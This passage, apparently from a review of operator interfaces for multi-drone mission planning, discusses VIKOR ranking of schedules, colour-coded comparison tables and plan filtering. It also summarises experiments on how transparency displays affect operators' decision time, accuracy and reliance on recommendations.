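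The operator rates the importance of twelve measures from very low to very high, including finishing time, cost, distance and several kinds of risk. A ranking method called VIKOR uses these ratings as weights. For each measure, it calculates how far a plan falls short of the best plan on the list. It then considers both the total shortfall and the largest single one. The table applies this to the three schedules from the example with adjustable weights, counting coverage and tracking equally and measuring each shortfall as a fraction of the range between the best and worst plans:

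| Schedule | Area coverage | Target tracking | Total weighted shortfall | Largest weighted shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Z | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.31 |

Unlike a weighted sum, VIKOR can rank the balanced plan Z first, if its settings put enough emphasis on avoiding one large shortfall.

The operator sees the remaining plans in a table with coloured bars, greener for better values and redder for worse, and can click on a plan to see its routes, tasks and risks. The table makes plans easy to compare, but the colours show only how they rank against each other, not whether any is good enough. If the slowest plan takes 62 minutes and the fastest takes 60, a strong colour contrast could make a trivial difference look important. If every plan is dangerously short of fuel, the best one may still look green.

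Removing similar plans can also hide the one the operator needs. The filter gives the most weight to differences in which vehicle does each task, so it may discard a plan that differs only in the sensor a drone uses. Suppose two plans send the same drone to the harbour, one using a camera and the other using radar. The camera plan scores slightly better, so the filter keeps it and removes the radar plan. An operator who has just heard that fog covers the harbour would want the radar plan but wouldn't know it existed.

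Hiding the alternatives also makes the top plan harder to judge. An operator who sees only that plan can't tell whether the next one was almost as good or far worse, or what using slightly more fuel might have gained. A button that shows the discarded plans, or a note such as "three similar plans use radar", would keep some of this information available without filling the screen.

The ranking can also influence which plan the operator chooses. Ramirez-Atencia and Camacho expect the operator to usually pick the first plan, but they demonstrated the system in two example missions and didn't test it with operators. The twelve measures don't include how soon the drones reach a particular place, so a plan that sends drones to the harbour last could rank first unless the operator gives the harbour a deadline. When the researchers added two urgent tasks mid-mission, the planner returned one new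 plan, which could be compared only with the plan already under way.

### How much detail is worth reading

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, measured how long people took to decide when given different amounts of information. They gave 142 students the same kind of vehicle choice, with and without a recommendation. One group saw no extra information, another saw the program's final scores for each vehicle, and a third also saw how the program had calculated those scores.

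| Information shown | Average time for a correct decision | Extra time over 40 decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.2 seconds | None |
| Final scores | 19.9 seconds | 3 minutes 48 seconds |
| Final scores and calculations | 15.7 seconds | 1 minute |

In a 20-minute mission with 40 proposals, showing only the final scores would take up an extra 19% of the operator's time, compared with 5% for showing the scores and calculations together. The display with more information was faster to use, probably because its symbols showed directly which conditions the program had counted. Designers can't estimate reading time just from the amount of information on the screen.

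Students chose the right vehicle 89% of the time with a recommendation and 85% without one. The extra information significantly improved their choices only when they also had a recommendation. But the improvement wasn't significantly larger with a recommendation than without one (p = 0.28), so this is weak evidence that the information helps only alongside a recommendation. Students were also slightly worse at spotting errors in the information when they had a recommendation (93% against 94%, p = 0.04). The difference is tiny, but it fits the concern that people check less carefully once a computer has suggested an answer.

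In the two newest experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, with 73 and 88 students, participants could choose whether to see the fuller display for each mission. Having the choice didn't improve accuracy compared with always showing either display, and in the first experiment it increased workload. Participants chose the fuller display in about 41% of missions. In the first experiment, they chose it more often for missions they had rated as difficult. Higher stakes didn't make them choose it significantly more often.

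These students had no other duties, unlike OPS-USERS operators. Earlier experiments that Tatasciore and colleagues cite found that fuller displays didn't make up for the harm from time pressure or a second task. The benefits also may not carry over to every kind of automation. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments on industrial plant control. Displays that showed what the automation was doing helped when it controlled individual components, but the third experiment found no such benefit when it carried out whole procedures.

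A schedule for four vehicles and a dozen tasks also needs far more explanation than a choice between two vehicles. A display showing only the changes from the current plan, with a one-line reason for each, would limit reading time, but the experiments on vehicle choice didn't test one.
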